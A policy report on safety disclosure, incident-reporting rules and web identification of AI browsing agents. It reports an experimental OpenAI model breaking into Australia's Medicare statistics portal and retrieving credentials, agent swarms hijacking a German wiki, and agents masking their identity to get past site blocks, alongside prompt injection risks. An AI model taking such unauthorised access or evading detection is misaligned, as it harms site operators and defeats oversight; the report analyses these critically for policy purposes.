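Fast product cycles make documents outdated. OpenAI supported Atlas for 292 days after its launch, until 9 August 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes list new builds on 24 February, 3 March and 10 March 2026. The February build made the agent more persistent at tedious work, such as going through hundreds of emails. An agent that reads more emails before giving up will probably meet more planted instructions, so a card written at launch might have understated the risk by March.

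Competition may encourage companies to release a product before its report is ready. In *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025), Axios expected the launch to intensify competition over how people and their agents use the internet.

Most agents have no safety report at all, whereas fast release cycles should produce many outdated ones. OpenAI published ChatGPT Agent's card in the month of its launch, and in September 2026 it covered dots with an appendix to an existing card. Short, dated appendices seem well suited to products that change every week. A developer that can write release notes for each build could also note when a build changes its safety test results.

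### Reasons to keep quiet

OpenAI has given one explicit reason for secrecy. It doesn't show outsiders the Atlas agent's full reasoning traces because, it says, access to them gives its own automated attacker an advantage over real attackers. This is a sensible reason to withhold the traces, but it applies much less to attack success rates, which reveal that some attacks work without revealing how to write one. OpenAI has published such rates for Operator and GPT-6 Astra, so it evidently doesn't consider them too dangerous to publish in general. It promised only to "share what we can" for Atlas.

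Companies seem more willing to discuss a weakness after they have dealt with it. OpenAI showed the resignation letter attack after updating Atlas. Opera publicly described a prompt injection flaw in Neon that researchers had reported through its bug bounty programme. It rated the flaw low-risk and addressed the reported attack the same day.

In a more general account of Neon's security, Opera (2025) describes blocking the agent from high-risk pages and lists further defences it was "exploring", such as filtering the model's output. Such plans reveal little to attackers or users.

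The vendors that declined to coordinate with Trail of Bits may have been reluctant to draw attention to unfixed flaws, or they may have thought that the findings were unimportant or that the user was responsible. Their refusal alone doesn't show which of these reasons applied.

Fear of lawsuits is a plausible reason for the lag, but this is conjecture. A published failure rate could help an injured customer argue that the developer knew about a danger, although it could also help the developer argue that it had warned people. OpenAI's post on Atlas doesn't mention legal risk.

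A browser agent may also work better if websites mistake it for a person, which would give its developer a reason to stay vague about how it behaves. Comet and Neon fit this explanation. The Index's annotators found no published user-agent string (the text a browser sends to identify itself) for Comet, and Neon uses the same strings as ordinary browsers.

Sixteen of the 30 agents have no clear statement on how they behave on websites. This is especially common among enterprise platforms, which often reach the web through another company's scraping or search service and so have less need to pass as human visitors.

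Some developers with a strong motive to stay silent about their agents' web conduct have been quite open about it. Browser Use advertises browsing "like a human", and Meta told engineers that Muse's visits would appear as the user's own. Perplexity publicly defends ignoring websites' instructions to crawlers, arguing that its assistants "work just like a human assistant". Web conduct also isn't one of the Index's eight safety fields, so this motive can't explain the gaps in them.

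### What buyers ask for

Security certificates are much more common in the Index than published safety results. A likely reason is that large companies won't buy software without certain certificates, while consumers generally don't ask for them and buyers generally don't ask for tests of agents.

The browser products fit this explanation. Perplexity sells Comet to businesses and individuals and claims compliance with SOC 2, a common audit standard for how a company protects customer data. Opera offers Neon to individuals, and the only standard listed in its Index entry is a Norwegian transparency law.

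OpenAI's Atlas browser is a stronger example because the same product was offered to both consumers and businesses. *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, a help page from when Atlas was still offered, describes it as generally available to consumers but still in beta for businesses. The page lists eleven areas that Atlas did not yet fully cover. For example, Atlas fell outside OpenAI's SOC 2 and ISO certifications and did not send activity records to the company's compliance system. OpenAI told businesses not to use it with regulated, confidential or production data.

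Meanwhile, consumers could use the same browser for their bank accounts and medical records. OpenAI advised them to keep the agent signed out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and give narrow instructions. This advice is useful, but users still have to work out which protections are missing.

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight products for enterprises and two for governments, with the audits that cover each. The list did not include Atlas on 28 July 2026, twelve days before Atlas stopped working.

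Buyers' demands therefore probably explain which documents exist. They don't explain why enterprise agents have so many gaps in the Index, unless business buyers have accepted certificates without asking for attack success rates.

Demand can also come from experts. When Atlas launched, the software developer Willison asked for "a deep explanation" of its defences against prompt injection and complained that the main defence seemed to be relying on users to watch the agent. He later updated his post with information from Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. OpenAI published its detailed post in December. Willison's request may not have affected the timing, but the post provided much of what he had asked for, apart from the numbers.

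### Safety-washing or a problem of measurement?

A company is safety-washing when it creates an impression of safety without providing evidence for it. Staufer and colleagues see "a weaker form" of this among agent developers, who publish broad principles but disclose test evidence selectively.

Information is much scarcer on safety than on other subjects. In the Index, 135 safety fields are blank, or 56% of them. If the overall total of 227 blanks uses the same definition, only 92 of the other 1,110 fields were blank, or 8%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the other fields include the agent's name, website and price, which almost any product on sale has.

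Capability benchmarks are a better comparison for safety results, since both require testing. Developers report benchmark scores for nine agents and safety results for five, a difference of only four. They report neither for at least 16 of the 30 agents. "Safety-washing" seems the wrong term for those products, because their developers publish few test results of any kind.

The charge of selective disclosure also assumes that the developer has evidence and chooses to withhold it. The Index can't establish this because it uses only public information. The charge is strongest for Atlas because OpenAI clearly had tests. But OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and a company trying to make users feel safe would probably have left that out. Outsiders can't tell whether Perplexity and Opera are withholding results for Comet and Neon or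 have none.

Some of the apparent lag also comes from the counting rules. Staufer and colleagues told annotators to ignore tests of a base model alone "unless properly contextualized". Claude Code still received credit in four fields for material in the Opus 4.5 card, and Opera Neon is blank in exactly those four. Neon also runs on models whose providers publish safety reports, so it might have matched Claude Code's perfect score if annotators had treated it as generously.

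Anthropic makes both Claude Code and its model, whereas Opera switches between other companies' models, so there is some reason to treat the two differently. Still, the whole difference in documentation between the best-documented agent in the Index and a roughly average one depends on whether the annotators accepted the model's tests.

Counting more model reports as agent documentation would make the lag look smaller, but users would still lack the same information. No report from OpenAI or Google could show how reliably Opera's Neon stops before a payment or whether its block on banking sites works. Opera would have to test both itself. If it already has, it could supply two of the missing items by publishing its methods and results.

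## Which rules require developers to document these agents or report failures?

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States would require Opera to publish how reliably Neon stops before a payment. Those laws mostly apply to companies that train large models, and much of the documentation they require goes to regulators. The duties to report failures are also narrow. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal. The agency heard about it 12 weeks later, and no rule seems to have given OpenAI a deadline for telling it.

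### What each rule asks for

| Rule and starting date | Applies to | What they must write | Who sees it | Agent or base model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Model providers | Technical documentation, guidance for companies building on the model, a summary of training data | Regulators and those companies; the public gets the summary | Base model |
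| EU AI Act, Article 50 (2 August 2026) | Companies whose systems deal with people or generate content | A notice that the person is dealing with AI; marks on synthetic content | The people concerned | Agent |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028) | Mainly providers of systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring | Technical file, instructions, entry in an EU database | Regulators and deployers; the public sees part of the database | Agent |
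| EU Cyber Resilience Act (incident reports since 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027) | Makers of software and connected devices | Reports of exploited flaws; later a technical file and user instructions | Authorities and users | Agent, if it comes as software |
| California SB 53 (1 January 2026) | Developers of very large models | A report on each new model, incident reports and, for the biggest firms, a safety framework | The public, except for incident reports | Base model |
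| New York RAISE Act (1 January 2027) | Large developers of such models | A safety framework and incident reports | The public and the state | Base model |

The EU's AI Act places the most requirements on model providers. Under Article 53, they must document a model's training, testing and evaluation results and give regulators the documents on request. They must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, including how it interacts with outside software. This would include information on computer use, but customers of the finished agent have no right to see it. Providers of the most powerful models must also run adversarial tests and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

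Article 50 does apply to the finished agent, but it requires very little. People dealing directly with an AI system must be told that it is one, unless that is obvious, as it would be to someone who has installed a ticket-buying agent. The duty could have more effect when the agent writes to someone at the railway, though it is less clear how far the article protects people whom an agent contacts while carrying out a task. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, kept the original date of 2 August 2026 for this notice duty. It allowed extra time, into late 2026, only for systems already on the market, and only for putting machine-readable marks on synthetic content, which an agent that mostly clicks rarely produces.

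The Omnibus made a much bigger change to the high-risk rules, which come closest to requiring the documentation described at the start of this report. These rules require a technical file on the whole system, automatic logs, instructions for the deployer and a means of human oversight. They now start in December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A general-purpose browser agent isn't on the list, but it would come under these rules if a company offered it for one of the listed uses, such as screening job applicants.

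The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, may cover more agents than the AI Act's high-risk rules do, although it has no provisions specific to agents. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. It must also inform the affected users. The law defines a vulnerability broadly enough that a repeatable prompt injection could plausibly count, although a company might argue that the weakness lies in a model supplied by another company.

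California's SB 53 requires developers to publish more than the EU rules for general-purpose models do. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that only a few companies reach. They must publish a report with each new model, covering its intended uses and any restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An agent failure such as sending someone's password reset code to a stranger falls far below that threshold.

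California's SB 53 requires a report for a new or substantially modified model, but not for a new product built around an existing model. The law would therefore probably not have required a card for Atlas even if it had been in force at the launch. The AI Agent Index found the same gap in voluntary reporting.

After amendments in 2026, New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California. At the federal level, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative in early 2026 on standards for AI agents, covering how agents should identify themselves and prove what they may do. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. A large buyer could put them in a contract, which may get results sooner than a statute, given how well security certificates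 have done in the Index.

### A small company with a rented model

Suppose a twelve-person company in Berlin sells a browser extension that buys train tickets. It rents its model from a large American provider and writes its own code for confirming purchases. Its customers live in Europe, California and New York.

The company isn't a model provider under the AI Act. Under 2025 Commission guidelines, a business that modifies someone else's model becomes a new provider only if, as a rule of thumb, the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Writing instructions and adding a confirmation step takes almost no computing power. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply either, because the company hasn't trained a frontier model.

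The company does have to comply with Article 50, which it could probably do with one line of text. If attackers exploit the extension, the Cyber Resilience Act requires the company to warn the authorities and its users. From December 2027, the Act also requires a technical file, which regulators can request, and security instructions for users. If the company ran the agent in its own cloud and sold access through a website, the Act might not apply, because it covers an online service only if a product depends on that service.

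As of late 2026, the only fact these rules clearly require the company to publish about its agent is that it is an AI. The company doesn't have to report how often attacks on the agent succeed, how often the agent makes payments without asking, or even which model it runs on. The model's provider must give the company documentation on the model, but the company has no duty to pass any of it on to customers.

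The company could voluntarily publish an attack success rate of, say, 3%, but it would then have to be able to defend the number, because general consumer law forbids misleading claims. A competitor that publishes nothing takes less of a risk. The documentation rules understandably exempt small companies, because a long system card would be a heavy burden for twelve people. But the thresholds in California and New York depend on computing power and revenue, whereas much of the danger to a user depends on which accounts the agent can open and whether it asks before paying. Even a small company could publish a page of dated test results without a heavy burden.

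If the company adapts the extension to screen job applicants, from December 2027 it will need the full technical file, instructions for employers and an entry in the EU database. These far more demanding rules would apply because of what the company says the product is for, even with the same software, model and twelve people.

### Voluntary commitments

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is the most detailed voluntary scheme. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. Signatories with the most powerful models promise to send the AI Office a report on each model's safety, and to publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks. That condition gives companies considerable discretion to publish nothing. Signatories can also use the code to show compliance with the AI Act, so it has more force than an ordinary pledge.

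On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these measures commits a company to publishing anything, including the auditor's report. The accord has no legal force, and Perplexity, Opera and the developers of most other agents in the Index didn't sign it.

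Developers also promise disclosure in their own safety frameworks, but they set the terms themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI conceded that it needed to expand its disclosure of misalignment, meaning behaviour that nobody intended. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the company as saying that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour during training, evaluation or use. OpenAI had by then known about the Australian incident for several weeks.

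### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it didn't intend to release. The model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. According to an OpenAI statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one of the model's tasks was to use published statistics to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

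Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, reports that the breach occurred between about 4 and 5am on 19 June. It was still 18 June in the United States, which is probably why other accounts give that date. Without an account or password, the agent got the portal's server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

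No published account establishes that the agent used a graphical browser. Running commands on a server through its public interface sounds more like sending web requests directly than clicking through pages. OpenAI says that at two other Australian sites, its models queried chart data directly and made requests through a programming interface. In one case they also used third-party browsing services, so a browser may have played some part. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* noted that the precise method was not public. The incident probably doesn't involve a computer-using agent in the sense used here, so it shouldn't count as evidence about how often such agents misbehave. It is still relevant to reporting, because none of the rules above sets a different deadline for agents that operate graphical interfaces.

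OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. By then, the breach had gone unnoticed for 54 days. Services Australia found out 29 days later, when OpenAI emailed it on 10 September.

OpenAI emailed an address for public tip-offs and described a "security vulnerability". Services Australia found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived, and the public learned of it on 24 September. A legal deadline for OpenAI wouldn't have prevented the delays after the email arrived, but OpenAI might have prevented them by telling the right people plainly that one of its models had broken in.

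OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach by OpenAI's model might never have come to light without the company's email. The government's own monitoring had missed it, so the agency depended entirely on OpenAI to report it.

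The first notice was inaccurate even though it was delayed to establish the facts. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement, as IT-Online reproduces it, says that the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. An agency needs to know quickly about stolen credentials so that it can change them. This favours an early warning followed by corrections, which the Cyber Resilience Act requires for flaws in a company's own products.

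### Did any rule set a deadline for telling the agency?

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The companies have an interest in saying so, but the rules seem to support them.

| Rule | Who must tell whom | Deadline | The Medicare incident |
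|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Probably outside: no injury and no catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer tells the state | 72 hours | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a powerful model tells the AI Office | Without undue delay | Probably outside: unreleased model, no serious harm reported |
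| EU code of practice | Signatory tells the AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Doubtful: unreleased model, Australian victim |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer tells authorities and its own users | 24 hours for an early warning | Outside: not a product on the EU market |
| Australian Privacy Act | Organisation holding the data tells the regulator and the people affected | Up to 30 days to assess, then as soon as practicable | Outside: no personal information known to be involved |

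If an AI agent breaks into an organisation's systems, none of these rules requires the agent's developer to tell that organisation. The Privacy Act, like most data breach laws, makes the organisation that holds the data responsible for reporting a breach. That makes sense when the intruder is a criminal who would never report the crime, but it works badly when the intruder is an AI system, its developer has a complete record of what happened, and the victim has noticed nothing.

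Much of the AI Act also applies only when a company places a model or system on the European market, and this model was for internal use. SB 53 covers internal use, since it requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks that such use creates, but a breach that exposed aggregate health statistics is too small to qualify. Even if SB 53 had covered the incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to a California office by 27 August, and the law doesn't require that office to pass the report on to the Australian government.

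Deadlines that run from discovery also don't limit how long discovery takes. A 72-hour rule would have brought the Australian notice forward from 10 September to 15 August, cutting the delay from 83 days to 57. The remaining delay depended on how soon OpenAI looked at its own logs. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. This had allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

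Without a reporting rule, OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 varied widely. OpenAI notified the New South Wales government within 48 hours and Services Australia after 12 weeks. When a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site, OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Fortune (2026) says that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. These cases aren't a controlled comparison, because they differ in seriousness and OpenAI changed its practice between them. But the 48-hour notice came after a public scandal, in the week before OpenAI had to appear before a parliamentary committee.

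The number of cases also makes informal handling hard to defend. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving misaligned agents. In October it was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the search goes back to November 2025. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases involving Australian government websites. Nobody outside the two companies appears to have checked their results.

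### What Australia plans to require

The government began a rapid review on the day it disclosed the breach. The *Terms of Reference*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, asked for recommendations on what AI firms should have to report, how serious an incident must be to require a report, and who should receive it. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose penalties.

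The review recommended that the Australian government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", for misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Several headlines overstated this by saying that Australia would make reporting compulsory. Albanese's statements were firmer than the recommendation, and his government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Until parliament passes it, an AI company whose agent breaks into an Australian website will probably still be free to decide when to disclose the break-in. The government hasn't published the review's findings, which makes it harder to judge whether the recommendations fit what went wrong.

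Another recommendation is to explore protecting developers that promptly report incidents and near misses. This is probably wise, because a developer that expects punishment for every report has a reason not to search its logs thoroughly. A further recommendation is that officials consider making it a criminal offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model it developed. Depending on the drafting, the two could conflict, since a developer's prompt report might be the main evidence for prosecuting it.

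The government is also considering whether to require safety frameworks to be published and independent evaluation of models to be allowed. As described so far, these requirements would apply to AI companies and "their models", so the Berlin company, which rents its model, might again have nothing to publish. Mandatory incident reporting could apply to it, depending on whether the law covers the company that trained the model or the one that deployed the agent.

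## Can an agent's actions be told apart from a person's and traced afterwards?

Services Australia learned that an OpenAI model had broken into its portal only because OpenAI told it. Operators of ordinary websites often know just as little about the computer-using agents that visit them. A growing number of agents that run in a developer's cloud sign their requests, which lets a site check which company sent them. An agent in the user's own browser is much harder to tell from the user. In both cases, the site can't see what the user asked for, so tracing a mistake usually depends on logs the developer may not have kept.

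### What reaches the website

When an agent opens the railway's booking page, the site receives a user-agent string, an internet address, any login cookies, and a pattern of clicks and keystrokes.

A user-agent string doesn't always name the agent. OpenAI's example string for its search crawler describes a Chrome browser on a Mac and then adds the crawler's name, but ChatGPT agent identified itself as Chrome when Willison examined one of its visits in August 2025. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that an agent running on Chrome's engine may present itself as Chrome so that pages display properly, not necessarily to deceive. The bigger weakness of user-agent strings is that anyone can copy them.

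A request's internet address shows which network it came from. A cloud agent's address belongs to a data centre, and the developer can publish the range it uses. But *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) says that cloud companies share addresses among customers and reassign them, so a list of trusted addresses soon becomes outdated. An agent in the user's browser has the user's address. The AI Agent Index entry for Comet records that Comet's requests appear to come from the user's home connection, and cites outside reports that Comet sends the same user-agent string as Chrome.

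Login cookies identify the customer's account to the railway, but they are the same whether the customer or the agent clicks. That leaves only behaviour to tell the two apart, and it gives probabilities at best. Fingerprint's *How to Detect ChatGPT Dots* warns that OpenAI's dots work in a real browser, so the usual signs of automation don't appear. Fingerprint sells detection software, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty. Sites can also make the opposite mistake and stop an agent they have reason to admit. According to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, Walmart's human-verification checks interrupted Meta's Muse even though Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners.

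Even a website that always detects automation might not be able to tell which actions a local browser agent took and which the user took. Suppose a user searches for trains by hand, lets Claude in Chrome pick one, and then types in her own card number. Every step comes from the same browser, IP address and login. The railway might correctly conclude that software did some of the work and still not know whether the user or Claude clicked "Confirm Purchase".

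At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index had no documentation showing that they disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI. Only seven published a stable user-agent string and IP address ranges that a site could check. Six explicitly used Chrome-like user-agent strings and residential or local IP addresses.

The University of Cambridge describes those six agents as using code and IP addresses designed to mimic human browsing and get past anti-bot protections. That is partly unfair, because any software running in a person's browser will use that person's IP address, whatever its developer intended. Developers have more choice over whether their agent sends Chrome's user-agent string with nothing added.

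### How an agent signs a request

Request signing replaces a name that anyone can copy with one that only the holder of a secret key can use. The underlying standard, HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), was published in February 2024. In May 2025, the web infrastructure company Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, a version of the standard for bots and agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted Web Bot Auth as a working group draft on 1 September 2026, so details may still change.

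Under the draft, which Meunier works on at Cloudflare and Major at Google, a signed visit to the railway goes like this:

1. The developer creates a pair of mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, normally at a fixed location on its own web domain.
2. For each request, the agent's software assembles a short text. This includes the railway's domain, the location of the developer's keys, an identifier for the key, and the times between which the signature is valid. It can also include the type of request and the particular page.
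3. The software signs the text with the private key and attaches three lines to the request: the signature, a list of what it covers, and the location of the public key.
4. The railway's server, or a security company in front of it, fetches the public key and keeps a copy for later visits.
5. The server rebuilds the text from the request that arrived and checks it against the signature. If anyone has altered a covered part, or signed with some other key, the check fails.

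The signature on the visit that Willison examined covered the site's domain, the type of request, the page and the location of OpenAI's keys. It was valid for exactly one hour. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, while Rijo reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute.

Signatures that expire sooner are safer because someone who obtains a signed request can send it again until the signature expires. If the signature covers only the railway's domain, they can also attach it to a request for any other page on the site. Encryption keeps most outsiders from seeing the request, so the risk comes mainly from companies that handle the site's traffic.

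### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone with the developer's private key signed the parts of the request it covers. Meunier and Major explicitly leave out authorisation, delegation and the identity of the human user. They also warn that a valid signature doesn't show that an agent is benign.

The railway therefore can't tell from OpenAI's signature alone which OpenAI customer the agent is working for. The signature also doesn't show whether the customer asked for the cheapest ticket or a first-class one, or whether someone misled the agent. If hidden text in an advert causes the agent to choose first class, the software signs that request like any other.

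A purchase usually involves submitting a form, and the signature doesn't cover the form's contents unless the agent adds a digest, a short code calculated from them. The draft makes this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. A signature like the one Willison recorded could therefore help prove that ChatGPT agent submitted something to the payment page, but not that it ordered a Saturday ticket. The railway would have its own copy of the order, but couldn't use the signature to prove to anyone else that the copy was accurate.

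Signatures also get harder to use as evidence over time. Developers are supposed to remove expired keys from their websites, so a railway that wants to verify an old signature needs to have saved the public key with the request. The draft also has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The developer can only remove it and wait for each site's saved copy to expire, which takes up to a day in the draft's example, so a valid signature from the day of a theft could have come from the thief.

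A missing signature doesn't show who or what sent a request. Most web requests are unsigned, and an unsigned one may come from a person, a legitimate agent whose developer hasn't adopted signing, or an impostor.

### Which agents sign now

At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the Index that signed its requests. OpenAI has since withdrawn it, but the company's ChatGPT Work browser now signs its requests, and Fingerprint reports that dots do too when they browse from OpenAI's cloud.

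Google and Meta sign only some of their agents' traffic. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* describes an experiment that covers a subset of requests from Google-Agent, Google's name for fetches that a user triggers. Google still advises sites to rely mainly on the older checks. Meta hasn't announced that it signs requests. The evidence for it comes from Jérôme Segura of the bot-detection company DataDome, who noticed signed requests from Muse starting around 12 October 2026. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that he saw relatively few and gave no count.

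Smaller companies can sign too. Fingerprint's *Detectable Bots Directory* lists AGI Inc's agent and Anchor's cloud browser as signed. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which gives businesses a cloud browser for their agents, signs with the service's own key, though Amazon plans separate keys for customers. Until customers have their own keys, the signature on a visit from a travel agency's booking agent would identify Amazon's service and not the travel agency.

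A signature may not show which of a company's products acted. ChatGPT agent and ChatGPT Work's cloud browser give the same location for their keys, and Fingerprint classifies dots as "ChatGPT Agent". A railway using Fingerprint in November 2026 could therefore log a dot's purchase under "ChatGPT Agent", a product that no longer exists. Meunier and Major recommend that developers use separate keys and key locations for agents they want sites to tell apart.

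Agents in the user's own browser are harder to bring into this system. If a developer put the same private key in every copy of a browser extension, someone would probably extract it. Giving each copy its own key would avoid that, but the key could be used to track one person from one site to another. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individuals for this reason. The developer could keep the key on its servers and sign requests there, but it would then receive a record of more of the user's browsing.

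### The argument over robots.txt

Sites can more easily refuse an agent that identifies itself. For about thirty years, site operators have used robots.txt files to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. Each rule names a user-agent string and lists what that visitor may fetch. Compliance is voluntary, and Srinivasan (2026) notes in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement* that, according to the standard's documentation, the file is not a binding contract.

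Perplexity justifies ignoring robots.txt by comparing its agents to a human assistant, and the comparison is reasonable when someone asks for one page. A crawler may copy a whole site for its owner's purposes, whereas an agent might open a timetable for a user who wants to catch a train. Staufer and colleagues also acknowledge that the designers of robots.txt had crawlers in mind.

Cloudflare objects that agents lack a human assistant's limits. They can work all day, in parallel, without tiring, while much of the web's capacity planning and advertising assumes visitors who can't. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) includes among the costs to websites disputed purchases and articles that an agent reads without anyone seeing an advert. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling bots, so it gains if site operators agree. But its point about scale is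 sound, and it gets stronger the more pages an agent opens per user request.

The human assistant analogy is weaker as a defence of agents that hide their identity. Perplexity publishes two user-agent strings, one for its search crawler and one for fetches that users request. But according to Staufer and colleagues, Cloudflare documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic identifiers to get around blocks. Even if a customer's assistant may ignore a rule meant for crawlers, that doesn't mean it may disguise itself after the shop has turned it away. Amazon likewise complains that Comet didn't identify itself as an agent.

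Amazon's handling of Meta's Muse shows that robots.txt is of little use against an agent with no published name. On 22 September 2026, Amazon's file disallowed 99 named bots from the entire site, including one of Google's shopping agents. It had no rule for Muse because Meta had not published a name to use in one, as Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* explains. Amazon had blocked Muse by other means two days earlier.

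This gives developers an incentive not to name their agents, since the Google agent that declared its name got a rule against it and Muse didn't. Cloudflare's defaults may add to the problem. For new domains, they have blocked agents on pages with adverts since 15 September 2026, though the site's owner can change the setting. Bryan Becker, who wrote Cloudflare's paper, said that if sites shut out well-behaved agents, "another agent will come along that just doesn't follow the rules".

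### Permissions and identities

A site can use robots.txt to specify which pages a crawler may visit, but not what an agent may do on them. A railway, for example, might want to let agents search for trains but not cancel bookings. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file, agent-permissions.json, in which a site lists the interactions it allows and can direct agents to an API. The file would help honest developers comply with a site's wishes, but would not by itself stop others from ignoring it.

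A permission file could also make the web less open. A shop could allow its own agent or a paying partner's and forbid the rest, including an independent agent that helps a disabled customer use the site. Shops can do this already, but a standard file would make it easier. But the file would also replace vague disputes over whether an agent may visit a site with narrower ones over specific actions, such as placing an order. That seems useful, as long as people don't assume a restriction is reasonable just because it is in the file.

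A site may know what an agent may do but not whom to contact when something goes wrong. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a particular chat session, an identifier linked to information about it. An investigator could use the identifier to find the responsible company, and a site could use it to check whether the system had a safety certificate. Such an identifier is more precise than a signature that covers a company's entire service. Chan, Kolt and colleagues think the case for IDs is strongest where a system can have large effects, for instance by making payments.

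Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) addresses the same problem with Trusted Agent Delegation, a scheme for linking an agent to its user. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes Cloudflare's example of a personal assistant called Ezra who runs errands for four clients. If a client disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove who authorised it, because it dealt only with Ezra. If a client uses her to guess passwords, the bank can only ban Ezra, which also shuts out the other three.

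The scheme has four levels of identification, and a site would choose one according to the risk:

- At the lowest level, the site learns nothing about the user. That could be enough for reading a timetable.
- A session identifier links the requests in one visit, so the site can stop that visit without blocking the agent's other users.
- An account identifier stays the same across visits, so the railway could recognise a returning customer or a repeat offender.
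- The highest level uses an identifier that stays the same everywhere, such as a government ID or proof that the user is a unique human.

The highest level reduces privacy, because sites could combine their records and track one person across the web. An account identifier that differed from site to site would be much less intrusive. The developer could keep the list connecting each identifier to a customer and consult it only in a dispute. Users would still have to trust the developer with the list.

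Tools for Humanity, Cloudflare's partner in the proposal, sells a proof-of-human credential called World ID, so it would benefit if sites often demanded the highest level. Neither company has given a timetable for the scheme. Cloudflare's paper is mostly about agents on remote computers and only briefly covers local agents, which sites find hardest to recognise.

Anonymous tokens would protect privacy better. In June 2026 Cloudflare announced one such system, PACT, with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site that knows a visitor is human issues a token, which the visitor's browser can present to another site without letting either site track the person. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* notes that PACT was still a proposal and that it doesn't establish what an agent may do. Because the tokens are anonymous, they can't be used to find out who ordered a ticket.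 A site that wants both privacy and traceability would need the token for browsing and a traceable identifier for the purchase.

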